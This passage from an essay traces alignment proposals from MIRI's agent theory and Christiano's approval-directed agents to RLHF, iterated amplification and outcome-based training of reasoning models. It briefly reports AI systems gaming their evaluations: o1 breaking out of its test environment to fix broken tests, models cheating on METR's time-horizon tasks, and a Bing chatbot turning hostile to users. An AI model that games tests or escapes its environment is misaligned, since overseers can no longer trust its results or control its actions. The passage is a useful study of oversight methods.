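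By 2016, three of the eight topics on MIRI's research agenda covered the minority's ideas. One of them, "mild optimization", means pursuing a goal without trying too hard, as a quantilizer does. Taylor and colleagues credited some of the agenda's topics to conversations with Christiano. Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which includes the topic of scalable oversight, or how people can guide a system when they can check only a little of its work. His counterfactual oversight had addressed much the same problem.

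Funding was less evenly spread. The Future of Life Institute recommended $50,000 for Christiano's project on counterfactual oversight. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a further $3.75 million over three years. These sums are not directly comparable, because the first grant paid for a single project, while the others supported an organization that also published Taylor's work on quantilizers.

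The larger grants weren't an endorsement of agent theory either. In 2016 Open Philanthropy saw value in MIRI's work but was not convinced by its approach. Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained its staff's doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He thought that training systems to reason as people do, an approach he associated with Christiano, was more promising than highly reliable agent design.

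Karnofsky, whose critique had started the argument over tools, moved closer to MIRI's concerns. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had changed his mind fairly dramatically about the importance of risks from advanced AI, particularly about value alignment. This doesn't imply that he accepted MIRI's solution to the problem.

The two sides were also arguing in public, and some people contributed to both. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a post on why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions, and a follow-up by Taylor, who had invented the quantilizer, on the motives for highly reliable agent design. So by 2017 the minority's ideas had a funder's support and a place in two agendas. Few people were working on them, but the leading figures in the field knew about them.

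### Explanations and their dates

The success of deep reinforcement learning may have strengthened the expectation that AI systems would be goal-directed agents, but it came too late to have created that expectation. Taylor and colleagues introduced their agenda with its results on Atari games and Go, and *Concrete Problems* also pointed to its promise. But Omohundro had posted his paper in November 2007 and Bostrom had published his in May 2012, while the earliest Atari result that Taylor and colleagues cite dates from 2013.

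The 2014 agenda supports another explanation, that agents were easier to formalize. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that applied specifically to aligned systems, and that researchers could not safely hand over to an AI. They wrote that, of their three main challenges, designing an agent that reliably pursues its objectives offered the most questions they could already work on. They could start from Hutter's equations.

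Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of an ideal solution for general intelligence, and they compared the task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches a tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody could build the full tree, but later programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

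Their choice of topics therefore partly reflects what they could work out mathematically in 2014, and is a poor guide to how likely they thought other designs were. This explanation fits approval-direction well, since nobody had an equation for what a person would think after long reflection. It fits quantilizers badly, because Taylor's idea attracted only a small following even though she had an exact rule and a short proof.

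With hindsight, the most natural explanation seems to be that no capable predictor existed. Christiano's "easy case" assumed a machine that could handle ordinary language, which nobody had at the time. His posts and the 2016 agenda describe this difficulty but don't show that it put anyone off, and MIRI listed human imitation as a topic anyway. Nobody had a capable general agent either, but theorists could study an ideal agent without building one, whereas an imitator needs a person to copy and a program that can learn from them.

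Omohundro's paper appeared in conference proceedings and Bostrom's in a journal, while Christiano wrote on a personal blog on Medium. This probably limited his readership more outside the safety field than inside it. Safety researchers were used to informal publication. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about tool AI on a web forum, and Taylor and colleagues cited several of Christiano's posts. Someone who learned about the subject through machine learning conferences could more easily have missed the posts, particularly since Christiano's own preferences paper didn't cite them.

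In his replies on tool AI and act-based agents, Yudkowsky doubted that these designs would be safe. Christiano had worried since 2014 that approval-directed agents might be less useful than competing designs. These writings from the time are the best evidence that some people considered the ideas and rejected them.

A further reason concerns the expected speed of AI progress. In the 2021 interview, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete, and said that Yudkowsky would put a good chance on the gap being only about a month. With only a month, people would have little time to use one generation of systems to oversee the next, so they would need a theory of safe agents beforehand. Christiano's estimate would leave time for this bootstrapping to work. The 2014 agenda mentions a possible "intelligence explosion",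 in which machines rapidly improve themselves, but Christiano's estimate of Yudkowsky's view dates from several years after the proposals.

Researchers were still disputing the reasons for MIRI's approach in 2022. That year, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim called it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety and tried to sort the competing arguments for why it might help.

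## What language models took from these proposals

In 2022, OpenAI published its method for training InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. OpenAI started with a text predictor, taught it to imitate people, and then trained it on predictions of their approval. Developers later used much the same method for ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. The approval step came directly from Christiano's work, while the other steps came mostly from researchers who weren't working on AI risk.

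### The recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. A model trained only in this way continues the text it is given and may not follow instructions in it. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories, which could plausibly come next on a web page that began with that request.

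They retrained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote the answers they wanted the model to give, and the model learned to copy them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A reward model learned to predict these rankings by giving each answer a single score, *r*.
3. The model answered new prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying from the model that step 1 had produced.

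The reward model uses the formula from the 2017 preferences paper, with whole answers in place of video clips. Ranking four answers gives it 6 comparisons to learn from, and ranking nine gives it 36. In step 3, the model maximizes the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training, π₀ the model from step 1, and β the strength of the penalty.

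Suppose Dora asks for a letter to a customer who owes the theatre money, and β is 0.1. One draft scores 2.0, and the new model writes it four times as often as the old one did. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, which leaves 1.86. Another draft scores 2.5, but the new model writes it a thousand times as often, so the penalty is 0.69, which leaves 1.81. With a very large β, the model keeps imitating the contractors. With a β near zero, it becomes a maximizer of predicted ratings, much as a quantilizer becomes a maximizer when q approaches zero.

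| Stage | What people supplied | Computing used (petaflop/s-days) | Closest earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The text itself | 3,640 | Oracle or imitator |
| Copying demonstrations | Answers, in a set of about 13,000 prompts | 4.9 | Imitation |
| Training the reward model | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | not given | A forecast of approval |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, with no ratings | 60 | Approval-direction, with a limit like a quantilizer's |

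The last stage of InstructGPT's training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, and the figure was 71% when GPT-3 was given examples to follow. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some tasks, such as translation. Increasing β did not fully fix this and lowered the reward. Including some ordinary text prediction in the training during step 3 worked better.

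### How the ideas reached OpenAI's language models

Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that by 2015 he thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to train a system to produce actions that people rated highly. People, perhaps with help from AI, would rate each action by how much they expected to like its consequences. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. He worked on RLHF partly to show that they were wrong, so that people would take an interest in its deeper problems.

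When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered running the first experiments with simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, persuaded him to use real people from the start. That work became *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In mid-2017 Christiano also tried the method on a language model with Alec Radford, but the results weren't good enough to pursue.

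Geoffrey Irving, who joined around the same time, built a larger team that finished its first language project in 2019. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe came to lead the work of applying it, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 and Leike took over the team. Both men worked on the 2017 paper and co-wrote the 2022 one.

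The other steps have a different history. Claude Shannon generated text from letter statistics in the middle of the twentieth century. Language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of network that GPT-3 uses, and Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI. Neither project was about alignment. Copying demonstrations was ordinary supervised learning, which Christiano had already found throughout the industry in 2016. The KL penalty resembles the quantilizer, but Ouyang and colleagues justified it only as a way to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

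Their review of earlier work credits the 2017 paper and later experiments on summaries and writing style, but doesn't mention approval-directed agents, counterfactual oversight or quantilizers. Christiano's ideas therefore reached language models through his own experiments and colleagues, and there is little sign that his blog posts separately influenced the method.

### Millions of writers instead of one

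Christiano's copycat was appealing because it would never do anything the chosen person wouldn't do. GPT-3 learned from a huge number of writers, including swindlers and novelists who write about them. Dora would never cancel the theatre's fire insurance to improve the balance, but someone on the internet has probably recommended something similar. For GPT-3, the same assurance would rule out only what no writer would write, which is very little.

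Pretraining shares one property with the counterfactual oracle: the model can't improve its score by influencing a reader, because the text it predicts already exists. The oracle needed random erasures and an automatic judge to achieve this, whereas developers of language models achieved it incidentally by using old text. The property disappears in step 3, when the model's own answers determine its reward. Also, a counterfactual oracle forecasts a measurable quantity, while a language model forecasts what someone would write about it, true or false.

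The demonstrations come closer to Christiano's proposal, because the model copies a small group of people whom the developers selected and instructed. Even here, the researchers put the quality of the results ahead of accurate copying. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model became worse at predicting new ones, but they continued for 16 passes because the results got higher scores from the reward model and human raters preferred them. They chose among the versions by the reward model's score. Christiano had used the example of a block-stacking robot to show that the closest copy of a person may not be the most useful one.

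### Quick ratings and whole answers

An approval-directed agent forecasts what its overseer would say after long reflection, but InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, an average of more than 800 each. Spending two hours on each prompt would have taken a contractor most of a working year. The contractors had only a prompt's text from which to guess what its writer wanted, and two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor.

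Christiano had assumed that the designers would specify one overseer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflected several groups: the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, the customers who supplied prompts, and the contractors themselves, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The instructions asked contractors to reward humility, and the researchers suspected that this was why the model gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer began with the claim that nobody could predict the result accurately.

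During training, contractors' ratings put helpfulness to the user first. In the final tests, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. The training ratings therefore didn't quite match the researchers' priorities, and the model usually followed harmful instructions.

In one respect, InstructGPT is closer to Christiano's original idea than his own 2017 experiment, which trained robots to maximise predicted rewards over thousands of steps. InstructGPT is trained on single exchanges, each with one prompt, one answer and one score. It gets no reward for steering a user towards questions that would earn more praise later, so it avoids the loops that Knox and Stone found. Developers lose this advantage when they train models on the results of long tasks.

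Within an answer, though, reinforcement learning adjusts every token according to the whole answer's score. Christiano preferred to give each internal step its own standard of approval, V*ᵢ*, so that an agent wouldn't take steps its overseer disliked to reach a result she liked. If Dora's assistant writes a persuasive letter with one misleading sentence, a contractor who likes the letter also rewards that sentence.

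Christiano's approval-directed agent would predict ratings each time it acted, but InstructGPT does not. Its reward model is used only during training, which leaves the finished model with tendencies that earned high scores. In unusual cases, those tendencies may no longer match what a rater would approve.

Counterfactual oversight has had the least visible influence. In step 3, a prediction of human judgement replaces the judgement itself, as Christiano had suggested for decisions that nobody reviews. But he also wanted people to rate a random sample of the system's real decisions, chosen after the system had made them. The researchers could have repeated steps 2 and 3 many times, collecting rankings of the newest model's answers each time, but most rankings were of answers from models that had only copied demonstrations.

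Deployed chatbots seldom include the random checks. ChatGPT users can rate answers, and OpenAI uses the ratings in training, but users choose which answers to rate. They won't report mistakes they don't notice, so the reported answers aren't representative of the rest. Choosing answers to check at random would prevent this bias.

### What kind of thing predicts text

Language models also revived the argument about which type of AI people were building. Scott Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten that safety writers in the 2010s debated whether the safest design was an agent, an oracle or a genie (which carries out an order and waits for the next). In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in *Simulators* that GPT is none of these.

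Janus compared the trained network to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that move according to those laws. A character may have goals, such as a smuggler who plans routes and bribes, but the model would just as readily write a customs officer who catches him, or drop them both if the scene changed. Janus concluded that a good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goals, at any skill level up to its own. Christiano's term "mimicry" didn't fit well either, because it suggests a copy of one person, and most prompts describe situations that nobody has written about before.

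This account is helpful for a model like GPT-3. It fits InstructGPT less well, because training on ratings pushes the model towards one character, a helpful assistant, whatever the prompt. It also leaves open how skilled the simulator itself might become.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued against some people's assumption that a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers. He used an example like the one that had troubled designers of imitators, a list that gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The writer started with the primes, but a predictor has to factor the product to predict what comes next. It also has to predict experimental results that a scientist reports after running the experiment, and the particular errors that people make without trying.

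He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. A perfect predictor that draws its next words from its own forecast will still make human mistakes at the human rate, like a brilliant actor playing a fool. But its safety as an imitator then depends on it continuing to imitate people, and training on ratings or results teaches it to do something else.

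One reply was that Yudkowsky had shown what GPTs train on, but in his title he claimed to state what they are. Other critics objected to his comparison with "being a human", because human tasks also leave room for improvement beyond human ability. Nobody predicts every signal that will reach their own eyes, and people could always be better at chess. Whether a task is harder than being human therefore depends on how well it must be done. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that accurate prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. These criticisms don't refute that claim, but it doesn't establish how far any real network will improve.

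Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against reading too much into a model's training task. According to a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet a person doing arithmetic is thinking about numbers, not sensory input. Scott Alexander also cites research on how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line as points on a spiral in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating the spiral. Training for prediction produced that mechanism, but calling Claude a predictor would not have helped anyone guess it.

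### Looking back

In 2023 Christiano still defended his work on RLHF, though he thought people overestimated its effect on model behavior compared with other training methods. He wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well for commercial purposes at the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, which he considered harmful. Christiano answered that the convenient chat window mattered more, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

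The debate drew on two cases, but neither is a clean test of approval against imitation, because the models probably also differed in their data. OpenAI trained one model to copy the answers that reviewers rated highest, and trained its successor by reinforcement learning on a reward model. Christiano thought the successor was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile to users in February 2023 and which one outsider guessed had not been trained with RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained the chatbot badly.

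Christiano also considered whether RLHF was less safe than imitation when both produced equally useful models. He thought it probably wasn't, but he was uncertain and suspected that the difference was small. He criticized much of the older alignment research for working on problems that RLHF already solves instead of on the ways RLHF fails. He had also expected the successors of his bootstrapping idea, in which AI systems help people judge, to work on much smaller models than they turned out to need, and he estimated that he was off by a factor of about 100.

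By 2025 some of the criticism concerned the character that this training produces. Christiano's imitator had a real person to copy, whom the designers could choose for good judgement, whereas InstructGPT's contractors wrote as an ideal assistant that did not exist. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had badly underspecified this character, leaving the model to fill in the rest. Anthropic similarly concedes that the people who shape its Assistant don't fully know who it is, because much of its personality comes from associations in the training data that they can't directly control.

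nostalgebraist also blamed safety writers, whose published fears about future AI become part of the text from which models learn what an AI is like. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly everything in the essay but doubted that this effect was substantial.

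## Can imitation or approval keep up with the pursuit of outcomes?

InstructGPT learned from text that people had written and then from people's ratings. Critics of imitation and approval had long expected methods of this kind to fall behind systems trained directly on results. Their objection has five steps:

1. A system that does only what people would do, or what they would approve of, is limited by what people can do or judge.
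2. Copying a person accurately costs more than solving the task, because the copy must include details that don't matter to the task.
3. A system trained on results has neither the limit nor the extra cost, so it will eventually be more capable or cheaper.
4. Companies and governments in competition will not accept the weaker system.
5. Designers can strengthen the weaker system by loosening the copy or by searching harder for approval, but this gives up what made it safe.

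Such a scheme can therefore be safe or competitive, but not both. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued for steps 1, 3 and 4 in 2016. Yudkowsky added steps 2 and 5 in 2018, and in 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, gave another argument for step 2.

### Why tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) replied to Karnofsky's hope that people could use powerful AI as a tool and make every decision themselves. One of its arguments is the familiar economic one that human traders slow a system down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, better software can at most double the system's speed.

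People may also stop being useful. When grandmasters first played chess with computer help, they chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose Dora's assistant has to find the highest ticket price, up to £100, at which the theatre still sells out. If it tries prices at random, it may need a hundred or more trials to get within a pound. If it always tries the middle of the remaining range, it needs seven. Similarly, a collection of random robot arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system trained only on them would learn little about gripping.

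The economic argument is the better of the two. The argument about intelligence uses "agent" broadly enough to include a network that chooses which part of a picture to examine and software that picks its own training examples. Such choices improve predictions without giving the system any goal in the outside world. GPT-3, for example, selects which earlier words to attend to, though it was trained only to predict text.

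### The price of a good copy

Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would solve a real problem. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, he said it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but hard to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. A system trained to pass the first check may fail the second. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties.

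But Yudkowsky expected exact copies to be very hard to build. A Go program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that beat him. Likewise, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He concluded that a system able to copy a person exactly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and that someone would probably have built a cruder dangerous system first.

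A less exact copy of a person is easier to make but loses the guarantee that an exact copy would give. If the only test is whether people can tell the copy from the original, the copy may have any fault that people can't detect. Yudkowsky would have accepted a copy known to be the same person with a slightly lower IQ, but nobody knew how to ensure that a copy would differ only in that way.

In the comments on Cohen's post about imitating humans, Wei Dai argued that a planner needs to model people only as closely as its task requires, while an imitator has to reproduce a person's odd biases and the memories that a particular picture triggers. He thought this explained why reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation did.

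Cohen replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations they will actually face, whereas a planner must also consider how they would react to plans it never carries out. He agreed that reinforcement learning needs far less data for chess. But a system trying to take over the world would have to predict how people would reason about its moves and how to fool them, and he thought this would be about as hard as imitating them. Wei Dai accepted this for the sake of argument, but answered that a safe imitator would also need an accurate model of human values, while a dangerous planner could manage with a rough one.

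### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted his critics' standard. In Arbital's copy of *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he wanted an approval-directed agent to be able to do any task that developers could automate another way, without using many more resources. If developers could train a system to design a rocket because a rocket would help it make paperclips, they should be able to get the same rocket from an approval-directed agent, without unwanted side effects. In the 2018 exchange, he said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a scheme.

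He named three hopes on which the proposal depended:

- The system can explain its choices nearly as well as it can make them.
- With help from other approval-directed agents, the overseer can evaluate an explanation as if she were as smart as those agents.
- The system can't learn to undermine the evaluation.

The second hope is his answer to step 1 of the objection. In Arbital's copy of *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, the overseer may consult the agent while she rates its proposal. An overseer who may consult the agent also rates the advice it gives her, and so on. At first the agent knows too little to be useful, but as it learns, the overseer's ratings improve, and those ratings train a better agent.

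In January 2016 Christiano named a tidy version of this regress HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person, Dora, can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She is then consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies without end. Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely.

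Nobody can build the ideal version, so Christiano described practical ones. In one, a predictor forecasts what Dora would say after consulting the predictor. In another, a reinforcement learner maximizes the rating she would give after consulting the learner. His intuition was that the second could probably be made as capable as the learning method it used, and that the first probably couldn't. This is a large concession to the critics, since the version he expected to be competitive was the one that searches for approval.

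Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification:

1. Train a first assistant on work that a person can do or judge unaided.
2. Give the person many copies of the assistant. She splits a harder question into parts, hands them out and combines the answers. This is the amplification step.
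3. Train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, without the splitting. This is the distillation step.
4. Return to step 2 with the new assistant.

If Dora always splits a question into six parts, the first assistant stands in for one person, the second for 7 (Dora and six assistants), the third for 1 + 6 × 7 = 43, and the fourth for 259. Each takes about as much computation to run as the first. The limit in step 1 of the objection then becomes what a very large, patient organization of Doras could work out.

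### A winter show, one question at a time

Suppose Dora asks whether an extra winter show would make a profit. She splits the question into six parts, and a different copy of the assistant answers each one.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many performances? | 20 |
| How many tickets sold at each? | 80 |
| At what price? | £12 |
| Cost of cast and crew? | £11,000 |
| Cost of set and costumes? | £4,000 |
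| Cost of publicity? | £2,000 |

Ticket sales bring in 20 × 80 × £12 = £19,200 and costs are £17,000, so the show makes £2,200. An error in any one answer can turn this profit into a loss. If the true figure for tickets is 70 rather than 80, sales bring in £16,800 and the show loses £200.

Dora may also split the question badly. If she forgets to ask about heating the theatre, which costs £3,000 in winter, the show loses £800 even though all six answers are right. None of the copies can notice the omission, because each sees only its own question.

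Errors can also grow from one round to the next. Suppose a verdict depends on six answers, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong by enough to change the verdict. All six are then right about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). Designers train the next assistant on these verdicts, so it will be wrong about 11% of the time on questions of this kind. If a bigger question depends on six of its answers, all six will be right slightly less than half the time.

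Dora could ask three copies each question and take the majority answer. If the copies made mistakes independently, this would cut the 2% error rate to about 0.1%, and the chance of a wrong verdict to less than 1%. But copies of one assistant tend to make the same mistakes. If all three forget that schools are closed in the last week of December, they will agree on the wrong number of tickets.

Some questions may be impossible to split into smaller ones. Christiano's example was writing a good textbook on general relativity using copies of a person who has never studied calculus, each working for only one day. No copy could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, none of whom understood the theory.

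Yudkowsky argued that if a crowd of one-day workers produces a design that none of them understands, their good intentions don't carry over to the design. In the same way, honest clerks following a rulebook could run a dangerous program without knowing it. Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming a system of safe parts is always safe. He said dangerous behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimization, and he hoped to combine weak agents in ways that added ability without adding those kinds of optimization. He thought experiments would settle whether hard thinking can be split among such agents.

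The 2018 paper tested the training method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a simple program in place of a person. The method learned the tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with training on the right answers. But the researchers knew in advance how to split every task into smaller parts, so the result is little evidence of how the method would do on textbooks or theatres.

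### Go without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Its 2016 predecessor, AlphaGo, began by learning to predict the moves in human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training it beat the earlier version 100 games to none.

For a closer comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human expert games. This network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The objection predicts this kind of gap between imitating human play and playing well.

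Christiano (2017) nevertheless found the result encouraging. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he pointed out that the program has the same structure as his own scheme. One function guesses good moves. A search of 1,600 steps uses those guesses to choose a better move, and the program then trains the function to predict that choice. The search corresponds to Dora with her assistants, and the training is the distillation step.

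He didn't propose using the same search in the real world, where it would pursue a simple goal and ignore everything else. He hoped "thinking longer" could replace the search and make a system smarter without changing what it was trying to do.

The comparison leaves out the fact that every game of Go ends with a winner, which corrects the program when its guesses drift. Charlie Steiner made this point in the comments on Christiano's post, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than amplification in general. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, noted that people usually measure a Go program only by its strength. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore can't show whether repeated amplification preserves a system's aims.

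Another commenter, Ofer, estimated how much longer OpenAI would take to build a highly capable agent if every distillation step used only supervised learning that people could trust. He gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times as long and 60% for at most a hundred times as long. These are one person's guesses, and they measure development time, while Christiano's tenfold limit concerned a slower system. Still, Ofer was a sympathetic reader, and he was much less optimistic than Christiano, who in 2017 had put the chance that his basic strategy would eventually work as high as 50%.

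### Prediction, then outcomes

The next evidence favoured the minority. GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, summarize and write simple programs after training only to predict text. The first broadly capable systems were therefore predictors, and nobody had managed to build a goal-directed agent with the same range. Wei Dai's argument had suggested that such agents would come first. However, he was writing about imitations accurate enough to be safe, and nobody has shown that a language model is that accurate.

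Critics could also argue that users wanted more than predictions. Gwern later recalled that within weeks of GPT-3's release in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line to see whether it could act on its own. Others replied to the 2016 essay that training on fixed data would still produce most of the intelligence, with a comparatively small agent built on top. For about four years events fitted that view, and reinforcement learning used only a small part of the computing behind InstructGPT.

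In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning to reach correct results through that reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of outcome-based training alone.

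DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published cleaner comparisons in January 2025. To make R1-Zero, it took a model that had learned mainly to predict text and trained it further with automatic rewards, mostly for correct final answers in mathematics and programming, without human demonstrations. It then used much the same method on a smaller model, Qwen-32B, and trained another copy of Qwen-32B to imitate solutions written by R1, the finished version of its large model.

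| Starting point | Further training | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's large text predictor | None | 15.6% |
| The same model | Rewards for correct answers | 71.0% |
| Qwen-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 47.0% |
| Qwen-32B | Copying R1's solutions | 72.6% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for step 3 of the objection. Rewarding results more than quadrupled the score of a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

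In the last two rows, however, the smaller model did far better by imitation than by pursuing outcomes, and imitation needed much less computing. But the solutions it copied came from a model trained on outcomes. Distillation, half of Christiano's scheme, therefore works very well in practice. The other half is a person working with assistants, and DeepSeek used a program that checks answers instead.

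Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether outcome-based training adds new abilities or brings out old ones. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, models trained on outcomes did better than the predictors they came from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the predictors overtook them. In these experiments, outcome-based training mostly made good answers more frequent, which is also what a quantilizer does to its base distribution. A user who wants one answer and can't check a hundred still gains a lot from the training.

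These gains come from fields in which a machine can easily check the result. No program can mark Dora's publicity plan as correct, and a reward based on the season's ticket sales would arrive months later and depend on the weather. For such work, developers still rely on demonstrations and human ratings. Even for R1, DeepSeek added both, partly because R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read. Readability matters for Christiano's first hope because an overseer can't evaluate an explanation she can't follow.

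### What the gains cost

Training on results rewards any method that produces them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident can't establish a trend, and a system that only predicted text might do something similar if people wrote about such behavior often enough. But the incident is what someone would expect from a system that had learned to get results by any available means.

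Cheating also makes the gains harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varies greatly depending on how METR counts attempts where the model cheated.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, passes the test by cheating in three and fails in three.

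| How the tester counts the three cheating attempts | Success rate | Is the horizon at least eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 4 out of 10, or 40% | No |
| Leaves them out | 4 out of 7, or 57% | Yes |
| As successes | 7 out of 10, or 70% | Yes |

A company that wants working software should count programs that pass the tests without doing the job as failures. Part of the apparent advantage of outcome-based training then disappears, because the model has learned to satisfy the test instead. Safer training can also reduce performance. Even MONA, which rewards each step according to a person's judgment of it, can give up some performance to avoid such tricks.

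### Would rivals accept a limit?

Step 4 has held up well so far. Developers adopted outcome-based training within months of o1, and few held back on the grounds that imitation was safer. But how much a limit reduces performance depends on how much work it leaves to people. Gwern's trading system can become at most twice as fast because a person takes half of the decision time. If people took only 1% of it, the same arithmetic would allow a hundredfold speedup.

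John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a proposal of this kind in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He suggests building capable systems with a "leash" that makes them ask for human approval before any important decision. He calls the idea deeply flawed, along with alternatives such as pausing development or avoiding reinforcement learning over long tasks. A leash would let a system use any abilities it gained from outcome-based training, and would burden its owner much less than a ban on such training. It would also provide less protection, because it would depend on the system recognizing which decisions were important and describing them honestly.

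Christiano and his critics also disagreed about whether a safe method has to outcompete unsafe methods on its own. Ofer thought that some form of governance would be needed as well. Christiano said that he normally put the chance that things would be fine without any coordination at about 50%, and Wei Dai asked what "fine" included.

### A test that would settle it

None of these comparisons tests Christiano's proposal, because none includes an overseer whose AI assistants improve along with the system she judges. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, giving each the same computing budget, one on final results and the other only on the judgements of people with AI help. The tasks would have answers that the experimenters could check later but that neither the overseers nor the second model could see. The experimenters would measure how well each model did and how often its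 work contained faults planted or found by independent checkers.

The experimenters would have to repeat this test with stronger models and with tasks further beyond what the overseers could do unaided, since the objection concerns what happens as systems improve. If the second model still needed only slightly more computing to match the first, steps 1 and 3 of the objection would be wrong for those tasks. If the extra computing rose with each generation until the second model needed more than ten times as much as the first, the scheme would have failed by Christiano's own standard. If the second model kept up but hid as many faults as the first, it would be competitive but unsafe, as predicted in step 5.

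## Does a system trained to predict remain only a predictor?

Every proposal built on prediction assumes that a system scored only on accuracy will pursue nothing else. Some safety writers doubted this well before 2018 because they thought training for accuracy might produce an inner optimizer, a part of the system that pursues its own goal. The six arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject are of this kind. Their November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine* restates each one as numbered premises. It considers only human extinction, not smaller harms.

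### Choosing what to think about

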